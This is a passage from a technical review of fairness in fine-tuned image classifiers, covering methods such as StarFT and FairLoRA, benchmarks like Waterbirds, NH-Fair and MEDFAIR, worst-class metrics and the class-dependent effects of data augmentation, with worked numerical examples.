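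Pretraining a model to be fair doesn't guarantee that it will stay fair after fine-tuning. Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*, trained a small network on census records with a demographic-parity constraint, then fine-tuned its last layer on new records without the constraint. When they plotted the features of people with positive predictions, men and women still formed two visible groups, although less distinctly than with an unconstrained network. The plot is only suggestive, and the data are not images. To reduce the bias, they estimate how much each weight matters for predictions about men and about women, average the two estimates, and start fine-tuning from a low-rank last layer that preserves the weights important to both.

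### Keeping the model close to its pretrained state

When the pretrained model is less biased than the fine-tuning data, the developer has the opposite problem and wants to preserve what the model already knows. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *StarFT*, designed a penalty for this. They start from CLIP and continue training it to match images with captions. For each image they also write captions that name a background, such as "a photo of a [class] in the desert", using backgrounds suggested by a language model. The full loss is

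L = L_C + (λ/N) Σᵢ D(q̃ᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

where L_C is the usual loss for matching images and captions, and N is the number of images in the batch. For image i, qᵢ is the set of probabilities that the model being trained gives to the background captions of the other classes, and q̃ᵢ is the same set from the original CLIP. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets agree. If training makes the model respond to backgrounds in a new way, its probabilities drift from CLIP's and the penalty grows. The method needs no group labels.

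Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then tested it on Waterbirds, without any training on Waterbirds images.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no further training | 87.1% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.6% | 27.1% |
| Fine-tuning with captions | 87.2% | 21.5% |
| StarFT | 90.1% | 40.2% |

Fine-tuning with captions alone lowered worst-group accuracy, so ordinary photographs can strengthen a model's reliance on backgrounds even when nobody has deliberately added a shortcut. StarFT raised both average and worst-group accuracy. The 14-point gain in worst-group accuracy is far larger than sampling error on test groups of at least 642 images, but the resulting 40% is still less than half of what methods trained on Waterbirds itself have reached with CLIP features.

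On the other two datasets, StarFT's lead over ordinary fine-tuning was small. On PACS, where the groups are photographs, sketches and other image styles, StarFT's worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10.02, where the groups are two sources of images, the figures were 64.5% and 62.5%, and ordinary fine-tuning alone produced most of the improvement over the original CLIP.

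The background captions may also matter less than the name "spurious textual alignment" suggests. On four altered versions of ImageNet, fine-tuning with captions averaged 60.6% accuracy. Keeping the model close to CLIP on plain captions, with no backgrounds, raised this to 63.2%. Adding random words to the captions gave 63.8%, and adding backgrounds instead gave 64.2%. Most of the gain came from staying close to CLIP in general, although accuracy on ImageNet itself fell by two points with plain captions and recovered with background captions. Kim and colleagues give no such breakdown for Waterbirds, where the backgrounds are the shortcut and naming them could matter more.

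## How much depends on the dataset and the groups

With the same three pretrained models, FairLoRA's penalty usually helped the worst class on GeoDE but rarely on Waterbirds. Classifiers fail on groups for different reasons, and a method that deals with one cause may do nothing about another.

### Five causes of a difference between groups

| Cause | Example | Remedy that suits it |
|---|---|---|
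| Spurious correlation | Water behind most waterbirds | Balance the combinations of class and group |
| Too few examples | 56 training images of waterbirds on land | Collect more images, or more varied ones |
| Poorer images | An older scanner at one hospital | Take better images, or train features that ignore the scanner |
| Harder cases | Older patients with several illnesses | Add information, such as another test |
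| Noisier labels | Software that misreads reports in one language | Correct the labels |

Real datasets often have several of these causes at once. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2023), a benchmark for medical images, lists noisy labels, imbalanced classes and imbalanced groups for both of its large chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) argues that every method for reducing bias therefore depends on assumptions about the cause, even if nobody states them.

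A fairness penalty changes how much each training image counts. This can help when the images and labels contain information that the classifier needs but hasn't learned to use. It can't supply information that the images lack, such as the missing detail in a blurred scan. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) proves a version of this by dividing error into noise, bias and variance, a method that Zietlow and colleagues later applied to large networks. If noise (the error that even the best possible classifier would make) differs between two groups, a classifier can have the same expected error in both only if it has additional information or does worse than the best possible classifier.

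Suppose the best possible classifier correctly classifies 95% of younger patients and 80% of older ones, because the scans show less in older patients. A fairness penalty can then close the gap only by making the classifier less accurate for younger patients. Adding information from another source, such as a blood test, might raise the 80%. Zietlow and colleagues assume zero noise, but an image can have a single label and still not show enough to determine it.

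Wrong labels can make a penalty harm the group it should protect. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 200 of them ill, and software records 50 of the ill patients in one group as healthy. A perfect classifier flags all 200 ill patients in each group. Measured against the recorded labels, its false positive rate is 50/850, or 5.9%, in the mislabelled group and zero in the other. An equalised-odds penalty would push the classifier towards missing those 50 patients.

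Developers sometimes generate synthetic images for groups with too few examples, with mixed results. In *FairGen* (2026), training with images from Stable Diffusion, a standard generator, raised the equal opportunity difference on skin photographs from 7.56 to 8.19 but lowered it on chest X-rays from 0.61 to 0.43. FairGen's generator, designed to represent demographic groups equitably, narrowed the gaps without lowering results for the stronger group.

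Fine-tuning can reduce some differences that come from equipment. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues trained ten models of microscope images to depend less on scanners and stains. Before this training, the features of one model, Phikon-v2, clustered by hospital and not at all by whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards they clustered by cancer, even though the fine-tuning had used no data from the five hospitals in the test. Across the ten models, the average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and overall performance on other tasks also improved. The study did not examine patient groups, and such training cannot restore detail that a scanner did not record.

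### Waterbirds and datasets of people

The NH-Fair benchmark shows how much the dataset can matter. Each cell below gives overall accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. The groups are the two backgrounds on Waterbirds and the two genders on CelebA and FairFace.

| Method | Waterbirds: bird type | CelebA: wavy hair | FairFace: ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.63%, 84.20% | 86.57%, 83.76% | 66.76%, 66.34% |
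| Mixup | 87.67%, 85.99% | 85.61%, 82.74% | 65.40%, 64.50% |
| Resampling | 87.35%, 84.85% | 86.35%, 83.44% | 65.40%, 64.51% |
| DFR | 89.83%, 89.09% | 86.58%, 83.78% | 63.20%, 62.45% |

On Waterbirds, nine of the 13 methods raised both figures. Only two did so on CelebA, and one of them, DFR, gained 0.01 and 0.02 points. On FairFace, two of 12 methods raised both. Tan and colleagues infer that spurious correlations may be easier to fix than gaps between social groups, and that Waterbirds therefore overstates what the methods can do. They recommend judging fairness on datasets with socially meaningful groups.

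Their own results differ between two skin-image datasets. On Fitz17k, where the groups are skin tones, nine of the 13 methods raised both overall and worst-group AUC. On HAM10000, only two methods raised both.

Part of the contrast may come from how the test sets were made. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the type of bird in training but not in testing, so a method that reduces the classifier's reliance on it removes a cue that doesn't help in testing. Tan and colleagues split CelebA at random, so gender predicts wavy hair about as well in testing as in training, and a classifier that stops using it loses a useful cue. *SpurLens* (2025), a study of models that take images and text, notes the same change between training and testing in Waterbirds and adds that such models may make mistakes there because the pasted pictures look unnatural.

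The artificial design is also the best reason to keep Waterbirds. Researchers know what the shortcut is and can make it stronger or weaker. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, did this with a measure of how much a shortcut adds to a task's difficulty:

K = log [ P(worst group's labels | its images, reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | its images, ordinary model) ]

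The reweighted model is trained with more weight on rare groups. K is high if this makes the model much better at predicting the worst group's labels, and near zero if it makes no difference. K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between bird and background, and fell when they added noise to the background.

They also set three tests for a benchmark: ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups, different methods should get different results, and benchmarks with similar K should rank methods similarly. Waterbirds passed all three. But a benchmark that tests shortcuts well is a poor guide to how methods do on other problems. Among 22 methods with published results, DFR was the best on Waterbirds (K = 1.32) and the second worst on NICO++ (K = −0.47), another image benchmark.

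Bell and colleagues therefore suggest computing K for one's own data and choosing the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This gave the best or joint best worst-group accuracy on five of eight datasets, compared with picking the method with the highest average over many benchmarks. The improvements were small, at most about two points over the usual choice, GroupDRO, and on one dataset following the advice lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.6 points. K was low on the household photographs of Dollar Street, so methods designed to remove shortcuts may do little to reduce accuracy gaps between regions.

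### When balance between groups matters

Collecting more images of a group is expensive and doesn't always help. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that the benefit depends on how far apart the groups are in the pretrained model's features. If images of sick men and sick women produce similar features, and so do images of healthy men and healthy women, then training on images of men provides most of the information the classifier needs to classify women.

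They measure the distance by total variation. This is the largest difference, over all regions of the feature space, between the shares of the two groups' images that fall in the region. It runs from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups that never overlap, and they compute it separately for each class. Suppose it is at most ε in both classes, and a developer trains two last layers on datasets that differ only in their mix of groups. For any group a, their theorem limits the change in accuracy:

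|acc′_a − acc″_a| ≤ 2ε + |acc′ − acc″|

Within a class, each group's accuracy differs from the accuracy for the whole class by at most ε. This holds for both classifiers, which gives the 2ε term. The last term is the difference between the two classifiers' overall accuracy, which is usually small when the datasets are the same size.

The step from class accuracy to overall accuracy is valid only if the groups have the same disease rate or if the accuracy measure averages the classes equally, as in several of the experiments. For example, two equally large groups might have identical features within each class but disease rates of 50% and 10%. A classifier that is right on 90% of ill patients and 80% of healthy patients would have an overall accuracy of 83%, as would one that is right on 67% of ill patients and 90% of healthy patients. But in the group with the higher disease rate, the first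 would be 85% accurate and the second 78%.

To test the idea, Alloula and colleagues trained a model on part of a dataset, then fine-tuned it on 11 sets of equal size in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. They used coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. The digit task was to tell odd from even. Accuracy barely depended on the mix of red and green digits, but accuracy on digits under 5 fell sharply when the fine-tuning set contained few of them, and the same happened for digits over 5. The distance between the low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between the colours.

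The real datasets varied just as much. Accuracy on older patients' X-rays was the same with or without older patients in the fine-tuning data. On the skin images, accuracy for one source of pictures was almost 10% lower when fine-tuning had left that source out. Feature distance predicted which groups would benefit from being included, while three common explanations did not: a small share of the pretraining data, poor initial performance and imbalanced classes. The starting model had already seen every group, which makes leaving one out later less harmful, but the correlation with feature distance also held for models trained from scratch.

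They then tried two foundation models for chest X-rays, CheXagent and RAD-DINO, each trained on over a million images. The models' features differed most by type of imaging, such as the view or the procedure, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. As predicted, balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by two to three points.

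The evidence that distance causes the sensitivity is weaker. A penalty that reduced the distance by about 13% also reduced the slope of accuracy against group share, but only from 0.01 to 0.00. The groups were coarse, and we can infer little about any one ethnic group from results for white and non-white patients. These experiments changed how common a group was without deliberately changing its link with the label, so they don't contradict the large gains from balancing birds and backgrounds on Waterbirds.

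### Medical benchmarks

Medical images are a hard case because disease rates and label quality can differ between groups. Zong and colleagues compared ordinary training with ten other methods, including resampling, GroupDRO and several that try to remove group information from the features. They trained over 7,000 models based on ResNet-18, a small network, using ten datasets of X-rays, skin photographs, retinal images and scans.

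No method was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the gap between groups. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps and ignores groups, ranked highest for overall and worst-group AUC. Zong and colleagues suggest that it did well because it doesn't rely on assumptions about what causes a difference between groups, while resampling, for example, addresses only imbalance. Choosing among ordinarily trained models by worst-group AUC instead of overall AUC significantly improved results for the worst group without significantly reducing overall performance.

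An experiment by Jones and Glocker shows that the same labelling error can have different effects on different datasets. They relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained classifiers on the altered data and tested them with correct labels. They also measured how well a separate classifier could tell the groups apart. Its AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in MIMIC chest X-rays.

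Where this AUC was below 0.9, the wrong labels did no significant damage. Above that, accuracy tended to fall for the mislabelled group. A network that can recognise the group can learn a separate, faulty rule for it. For example, if a patient in the group has a 60% chance of disease, a network that recognises the group learns a probability of 0.75 × 60%, or 45%, and misses the patient at a threshold of 50%. If the network can't recognise the group, and the group makes up 30% of the data, it learns 0.925 × 60%, or 55.5%, and flags the patient.

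Later benchmarks evaluated foundation models. *FairMedFM* (2024) covers 20 of them on 17 datasets, but only three methods for reducing unfairness in classification. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, studied one model, Rad-DINO, in more depth. They kept it frozen and trained three kinds of classifier on its features to detect eight findings in MIMIC-CXR. They resampled the test images so that groups were equally represented and disease rates stayed the same.

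The largest classifier, which combines features from four layers of the network, was the most accurate on every finding. For pneumonia, its AUC was 0.855, compared with 0.791 for a plain linear layer. But it narrowed some gaps between groups and widened others, and only the gaps between X-ray views shrank fairly consistently.

Gupta and colleagues also checked how well race could be predicted from the features. It was hardest to predict from early layers, but the classifier that used them had some of the largest gaps, as did one that used a mix of early and late layers from which race was easy to predict. How easily a model can recognise a group is therefore a poor guide to how badly it will perform on that group, although distance within each class does help to predict whether more balanced data will change anything. The study covers one dataset and one model, and measures only AUC.

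### When the proportions in use differ from those in training

If only the sizes of the groups change, average accuracy changes but the accuracy within each group does not. A change in a group's disease rate is more harmful. Suppose 40% of a group was ill in the training data and 10% is ill at the new hospital, and an X-ray shows a sign that is three times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. For a patient with this sign, the odds of disease were 3 × 0.4/0.6 = 2 in training, a probability of 67%, but are 3 × 0.1/0.9 = 1/3 at the new hospital, a probability of 25%. A classifier still calibrated to the old rate will produce too many false alarms in this group. If the new rate is known and the disease looks the same as before, the developer can correct the probabilities without retraining.

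Some methods try to prevent such errors by removing all information about the group from the features. Jones and Glocker summarise a proof that this can't help when the training and test data have the same distribution. Removing the group information discards something useful if it helps to predict the label, and is unnecessary if it doesn't, because a well-trained ordinary model won't use it anyway. The proof assumes unlimited data, but it fits the results of *MEDFAIR*.

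Removing group information can help when the link between group and label in the training data is absent where the model is used. Jones and Glocker trained on biased data and tested on unbiased data. Removal helped the disadvantaged group without hurting the other when the images revealed the group clearly, but both groups did substantially worse when the images revealed it poorly. Results are less consistent when the setting changes in practice. In *MEDFAIR*, some methods that ranked above ordinary training on familiar data ranked below it on data from a different source.

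### What to measure before choosing a method

Checking the labels comes first, because every later measurement depends on them. A developer can ask experts to relabel a random sample from each group, and correct the labels if the error rates differ. Where a better reference exists, such as a biopsy, the developer can compare the experts' readings with it to see whether the images are less informative for one group. If the experts, like the model, are less accurate on that group, it probably needs better images or another test.

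Counting the examples of each class in each group, both in the training data and where the classifier will be used, shows which groups are too small to measure and whether disease rates will shift.

Three quick experiments can then help the developer choose a remedy. One is to train on a quarter, a half and all of a group's images. If the group's accuracy is still rising, more images should help. Another is to compute K, which requires one ordinary and one reweighted model, and a high value suggests a shortcut. The third is to measure feature distances between groups within each class, which show where balance is likely to matter. Small samples exaggerate these distances, so the developer should compare them with the distances between random groups of the same size.

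The list of groups needs checking as well. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested four methods on four partly artificial datasets and found that the choice of groups strongly affected how well each method worked. An accuracy gap between men and women may be a gap between two X-ray views, if one sex is more often X-rayed lying down. Checking what the classifier's mistakes have in common can reveal this before anyone pays for more images of the wrong group.

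## What happens to individual classes

A developer without a list of groups can use the classes as groups, since they are already labelled. FairLoRA does this with GeoDE's 40 kinds of object and Aircraft's 100 kinds of aeroplane. But people have much less reason to want a classifier to work equally well for ostriches and velvet than for men and women, and some classes are simply harder to classify.

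In *Classes Are Not Equal*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found large differences in accuracy between classes on ImageNet, where the 1,000 classes have roughly equal numbers of training images. A ResNet-50 recognised every ostrich in the test images but only 16% of the screens. Its accuracy averaged 93.1% on the easiest third of the classes and 59.4% on the hardest third. A pretrained ViT-B, fine-tuned on ImageNet, did better on both thirds (95.4% and 68.9%), but its accuracy on its worst class was still 20%.

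Velvet is hard to classify because it overlaps with other classes. The supplement to *Classes Are Not Equal* points out that bags and clothes can be made of it. Screens overlap even more with another ImageNet class, "monitor". *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) lists the two among pairs that are practically indistinguishable.

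Suppose two equally common classes contain exactly the same kind of picture. A classifier can do no better than give each a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on both. If a third class, ostriches, has a loss of 0.01, training can equalise the three losses only by raising the loss on ostriches to at least 0.69. A developer would do better to merge the two identical classes or accept either label. Sukumaran and colleagues concede that equal accuracy across classes is often impossible, partly because some classes have harder images, and say this is why they penalise differences in loss instead, but equal loss can be just as hard to achieve.

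### Hidden groups and false alarms

Equal accuracy across classes can also hide unequal accuracy between groups within a class. Suppose a test set has 300 bicycles and 300 stoves, with 50 of each from each of six regions. The classifier is right on 85% of the bicycles, with about the same accuracy in every region. It is right on 90% of the stoves from five regions but only 60% of those from the sixth, which is 225 + 30 = 255 stoves, also 85%. If the two classes also have similar losses, a penalty on differences between classes does little for stoves from the sixth region. This problem is realistic, since *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) cites an earlier analysis suggesting that, for certain classes, a classifier's confidence may depend on where the photograph was taken.

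A class's recall can also rise because the classifier predicts that class more often, which adds false alarms on images of other classes. Suppose there are 40 classes with 300 test images each, and the worst class is dustbins, with a recall of 85%, 45 false alarms and therefore an F1 of 0.85. A penalty makes the classifier predict "dustbin" more often, and recall rises to 90%. But it also mislabels three more images from each of the other 39 classes as dustbins. Those 117 extra false alarms lower the F1 for dustbins to 0.74.

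| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dustbins recognised | 255 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Other objects labelled as dustbins | 45 | 162 |
| Recall for dustbins | 85% | 90% |
| Precision for dustbins | 85% | 62.5% |
| F1 for dustbins | 0.85 | 0.74 |

No other class loses more than one point of recall, so the lowest recall rises by up to five points while the lowest F1 falls by at least eleven. Average accuracy drops by less than a point. Which measure matters more depends on the use, since a missed tumour is usually worse than a false alarm, but someone sorting a photo library may mind both equally.

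The conflict also appears in real models. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 image and text datasets. On the datasets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. A study that reports only the lowest recall or the lowest group accuracy can therefore make a method look better than it is.

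### The lowest of many scores

For a class with 300 test images and a recall of 85%, the standard error is about 2.1 points, and the 95% interval is roughly 81% to 89%. FairLoRA's GeoDE experiments have about 310 test images per class, so their per-class figures are about this precise.

The lowest of 40 such figures is less trustworthy than a figure for a class chosen in advance, because the class that comes out lowest has often had bad luck. The measured minimum is therefore too low on average. The bias is easiest to see for an imaginary model that is equally accurate on every class:

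| Test set | Classes | Images per class | True accuracy on every class | Lowest measured accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like GeoDE | 40 | 300 | 85% | about 80% |
| Like Aircraft | 100 | 33 | 70% | about 50% |
| Like ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | 80% | about 60% |

The bias is smaller when one class is much worse than the rest, because that class will have the lowest measured accuracy despite random variation in the others. The 16% accuracy on ImageNet's screens is far too low to be due to chance, but a lowest class accuracy of 50% on Aircraft could come from a model with no weak class.

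Two models tested on the same images usually have a similar bias, so comparing them largely cancels it, but some noise remains. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20 of a class's 300 images, the difference in recall has a standard error of about √20 / 300, or 1.5 points. FairLoRA's largest gain in the lowest F1 on GeoDE was 1.7 points, and the standard deviations reported with it don't include this error.

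A good report gives the number of test images per class, names the worst classes and includes a confidence interval for each accuracy. A researcher can remove the bias by using half of the test images to find the worst class and the other half to measure it, though with 150 images the standard error rises to 2.9 points. A researcher can also average the accuracies of the k lowest classes, which is still biased but much less noisy. *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) does this with the ten lowest classes of one dataset because the single lowest accuracy was usually close to zero.

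Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, also use the mean of the k lowest class accuracies. CLIP, given only the class names and no further training, correctly classified 64.1% of ImageNet's test images but none of those in ten classes. With the prompt "A photo of a" before each name, overall accuracy was 66.8% and the ten lowest classes averaged 3.2%. Combining many prompts raised overall accuracy to 68.2% but lowered the ten-class average to 1.2%. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because ten classes have only 500 test images, so the drop amounts to ten images, and combining prompts slightly raised the average with a larger CLIP model.

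Shao and colleagues also report the harmonic and geometric means of the class accuracies, which use every class and give those with low accuracy more influence. Both means are zero if any class has zero accuracy, so they suit a fine-tuned model better than an untrained one.

### Why some classes are harder

Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, trace part of the difference to how widely a class's images spread out in a model's features. In their simplest case, a linear classifier separates two classes whose features follow bell curves. The error on a class is

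error = Q(distance from the class's centre to the boundary / spread of the class in that direction)

where Q(t) is again the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Suppose the centres are 4 units apart and the spreads are 1 and 2. The boundary with the best average accuracy gets 95.2% of the narrow class right and 87.9% of the wide one, an average of 91.5%. Moving it towards the narrow class makes both 90.9%. Here equal accuracy is attainable and costs 0.6 points on average, unlike in the case of two identical classes.

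Kaushik and colleagues tested the idea on ImageNet with 11 pretrained networks. For each class, they computed the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix, which measure the spread in each principal direction. Classes with larger eigenvalues had lower accuracy, with an average correlation of −0.69. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship because it uses the eigenvalue with the strongest correlation in each network, and even a correlation of that size leaves about half of the variation in accuracy between classes unexplained. A wide spread may also reflect how varied a class's images are, rather than being the cause of low accuracy. Pictures of velvet, for example, vary so much that their features would be varied in any network.

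Which classes a fine-tuned model classifies well still depends on the pretrained model. When Kaushik and colleagues ranked the 1,000 classes by accuracy, an average of 31% of them moved by more than 100 places between one network and another. Some of that movement is noise, since each class has only 50 validation images, but a developer who cares about a few classes has reason to compare several pretrained models on them.

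LaBonte and colleagues found a similar pattern within classes. In a small ConvNeXt-V2 fine-tuned on Waterbirds and CelebA, the rarer group in a class had a larger top eigenvalue than the more common one in almost every run. The class whose groups differed more in spread usually also had the wider accuracy gap between them. But each image dataset has only two classes, so this match would occur by chance half the time.

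Cui and colleagues also attribute the poor accuracy on hard classes more to the features than to the final layer. When a class is hard because it is rare, its weights in the final layer are usually smaller, and rebalancing that layer helps. On ImageNet, the weights were already about equal in size, but some classes were still hard. Retraining the final layer, which works well on Waterbirds, may therefore help less with a class like velvet.

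They also found that models more often mistake images from other classes for hard classes than for easy ones. Rare classes have the opposite problem, because models don't predict them often enough. A penalty that gives a hard class more weight could increase its false positives, as in the dustbin example. Cui and colleagues report that reweighting lowers accuracy on easy classes.

CLIP also does worse on some classes than others. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026), CLIP's ten hardest categories are inconspicuous objects that tend to appear beside more prominent ones. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) altered ImageNet pictures in several ways and found that most alterations hurt some classes far more than others. The exception was changing the scale, which caused a drop of about 25% or more in every class.

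*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports CLIP's accuracy on classes left out of the training data after prompt tuning, which learns part of the text prompt and keeps CLIP's weights frozen. Over ten datasets, accuracy averaged 82.2% on classes used in the tuning and 70.3% on the left-out classes. On satellite images the figures were 91.1% and 47.5%, but on food and pets accuracy was slightly higher on the left-out classes. The paper includes no untuned model for comparison, so the left-out classes may have been harder from the start.

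### Augmentation helps the average and hurts some classes

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random crops of varying strength. The strongest setting allowed crops that kept as little as 8% of a picture. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%. Each figure is an average over 20 runs, so random variation between runs does not explain the drops.

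A crop can remove the object that the label names. If it keeps only the square cap from a picture labelled "academic gown", the network learns to classify caps as gowns. But Balestriero and colleagues found that weight decay also affects classes unevenly, even though it doesn't change the images. Methods that depend on strong weight decay, such as GroupDRO, may therefore favour some classes over others.

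Strong cropping in pretraining can still hurt some classes after a network is adapted to a new dataset. When the networks were frozen and given a new final layer trained on iNaturalist's 10,000 species, accuracy on one species was 70% with weak cropping in pretraining and 30% with strong cropping. This is an extreme case among 10,000 species, however, and part of the gap is probably due to chance. The effect on ImageNet also varied with the network. A statistical test at the 99% level, which could flag up to 1% of classes by chance alone, found that cropping failed to help 2.6% of classes with ResNet-50, 0.7% with a ViT and none with a ConvNeXt.

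Kirichenko and colleagues found that much of the harm came from ImageNet's labels. They rescored the predictions with newer labels that allow several correct answers per image. On the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most, the average accuracy drop shrank from 5 points to 1. Accuracy on barn spiders, for example, was highest under the strongest cropping when scored with the newer labels.

Some real harm remained, since about 53% of the confusions on the most affected classes were between similar objects, such as frying pans and woks, and 10% were between unrelated ones, such as bath towels and pillows. Leaving the harmed classes uncropped increased the harm. If a crop of a car shows only a wheel, the network learns to label wheels as cars, so the cropping needs to change for cars rather than wheels. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore weakened the cropping for the 50 classes that gained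 the most false positives.

| Random cropping | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Mild for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Milder for 50 classes with new false alarms | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

The last method gave the harmed classes nearly half the accuracy gain that mild cropping would have given them, and it lowered overall accuracy by a tenth of a point. With a small ViT, changing the cropping for just ten classes raised accuracy on the harmed classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Kirichenko and colleagues set the cropping strengths using mistakes on validation images.

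Cui and colleagues, by contrast, say that augmentation helps hard classes more than easy ones. Both findings can be true, since average accuracy on the hardest third of ImageNet classes can rise while accuracy on a few dozen classes falls. Other kinds of augmentation also affect classes unevenly. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) studies methods that blend images, and *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes a training method that reduced the differences augmentation added between classes on five datasets.

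RandAugment performed well in NH-Fair, which is still a reason to use augmentation, but that benchmark compared groups of people or backgrounds and would not have revealed a fall in accuracy on one class out of 40. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation, which takes one extra run when fine-tuning, and comparing the two models' misses and false alarms for each class.

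### Choosing a model by its worst class

A developer who has no group labels can also use the lowest class accuracy, instead of worst-group accuracy, to choose a checkpoint. Yang and colleagues measured how much worst-group test accuracy each selection rule lost compared with always picking the best checkpoint for the worst group. They averaged the losses over six datasets, four of images and two of text.

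| Rule for choosing a checkpoint | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 points | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Highest mean of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Highest worst-class F1 | 13.4 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy did best on average, and overall accuracy did very badly where one class was much rarer than the other. F1 did worse than accuracy, probably because it penalises false alarms, which worst-group accuracy ignores when each group lies within one class. A developer who cares about false alarms might still prefer F1.

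When LaBonte and colleagues chose a balancing method this way, they got the same method as they would have by using worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of online comments. Another rule that needs no group labels led to plain upsampling on Waterbirds, which lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points. The test was fairly easy because there were only a few methods to choose from.

All these datasets have only two classes. With 100 classes and 33 images in each, choosing a checkpoint by its lowest class accuracy would often favor one that scored well by chance, and the average of the ten lowest class accuracies is probably a safer guide. The rule can also miss a drop in accuracy on a small group within a large class. In Waterbirds' training data, only 5% of landbirds are on water, so if accuracy on those birds fell from 90% to 50%, accuracy on all landbirds would fall by only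 two points.

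## When a gain for the worst group justifies its cost

Improving accuracy for the worst group may not lower it for the other groups. Retraining CLIP's last layer on balanced data helped the worst group on Waterbirds without lowering average accuracy, but on CelebA it lowered the average by nearly four points. A developer should find out whether such a loss is avoidable before deciding whether the gain is worth it.

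### When groups really conflict

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, treat each group's average loss as a separate goal. They call a classifier Pareto-efficient if no other classifier does better for one group without doing worse for another. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, every such classifier predicts the probability of class y for an image x as

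h(x) = Σ_a μ_a p(x|a) p(y|x,a) / Σ_a μ_a p(x|a)

where μ_a is the weight on group a, p(x|a) is how common the image is in that group, and p(y|x,a) is the probability of class y for such an image in that group. If the image could only have come from one group, the weights cancel and the prediction is the best possible for that group. A flexible model can then do its best for every group at once. Some groups may still have lower accuracy than others, for example because their scans are less clear.

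Improving predictions for one group can worsen them for another when the right answer depends on the group but the image doesn't reveal it. Suppose a scan is equally common in two groups, but 60% of patients with such a scan are ill in the first group and 20% in the second. Weighting the groups equally gives a prediction of 40%, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 56%, which is close to the best prediction for the first group but far from the best for the second.

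When each group combines a class with a background, an image that is hard to classify is also hard to place in a group. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common. A blurred bird's features favour "waterbird" by 3 to 1, but its land background favours "landbird" by 19 to 1. If the two clues are independent within each class, the odds are 19 to 3 for landbird. Classifying all such images as landbirds is right 86% of the time but misclassifies every waterbird among them.

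Zhu and colleagues derive the rule that minimizes error averaged equally over the groups. It divides each group's probability by the group's share of the data, then adds the results within each class. Landbirds on land get 0.86/0.475 = 1.8 and waterbirds on land get 0.14/0.025 = 5.5, so the answer becomes "waterbird", which is right for only 14% of these pictures. If the groups were the two backgrounds, there would be no conflict, because "landbird" is the best guess for the land group as a whole.

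Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate how much of a cost is unavoidable when the goal is equal true positive rates or equal rates of positive predictions. For equal true positive rates, the best classifier uses a different threshold for each group:

1 / (2 − λ/π₁) and 1 / (2 + λ/π₀)

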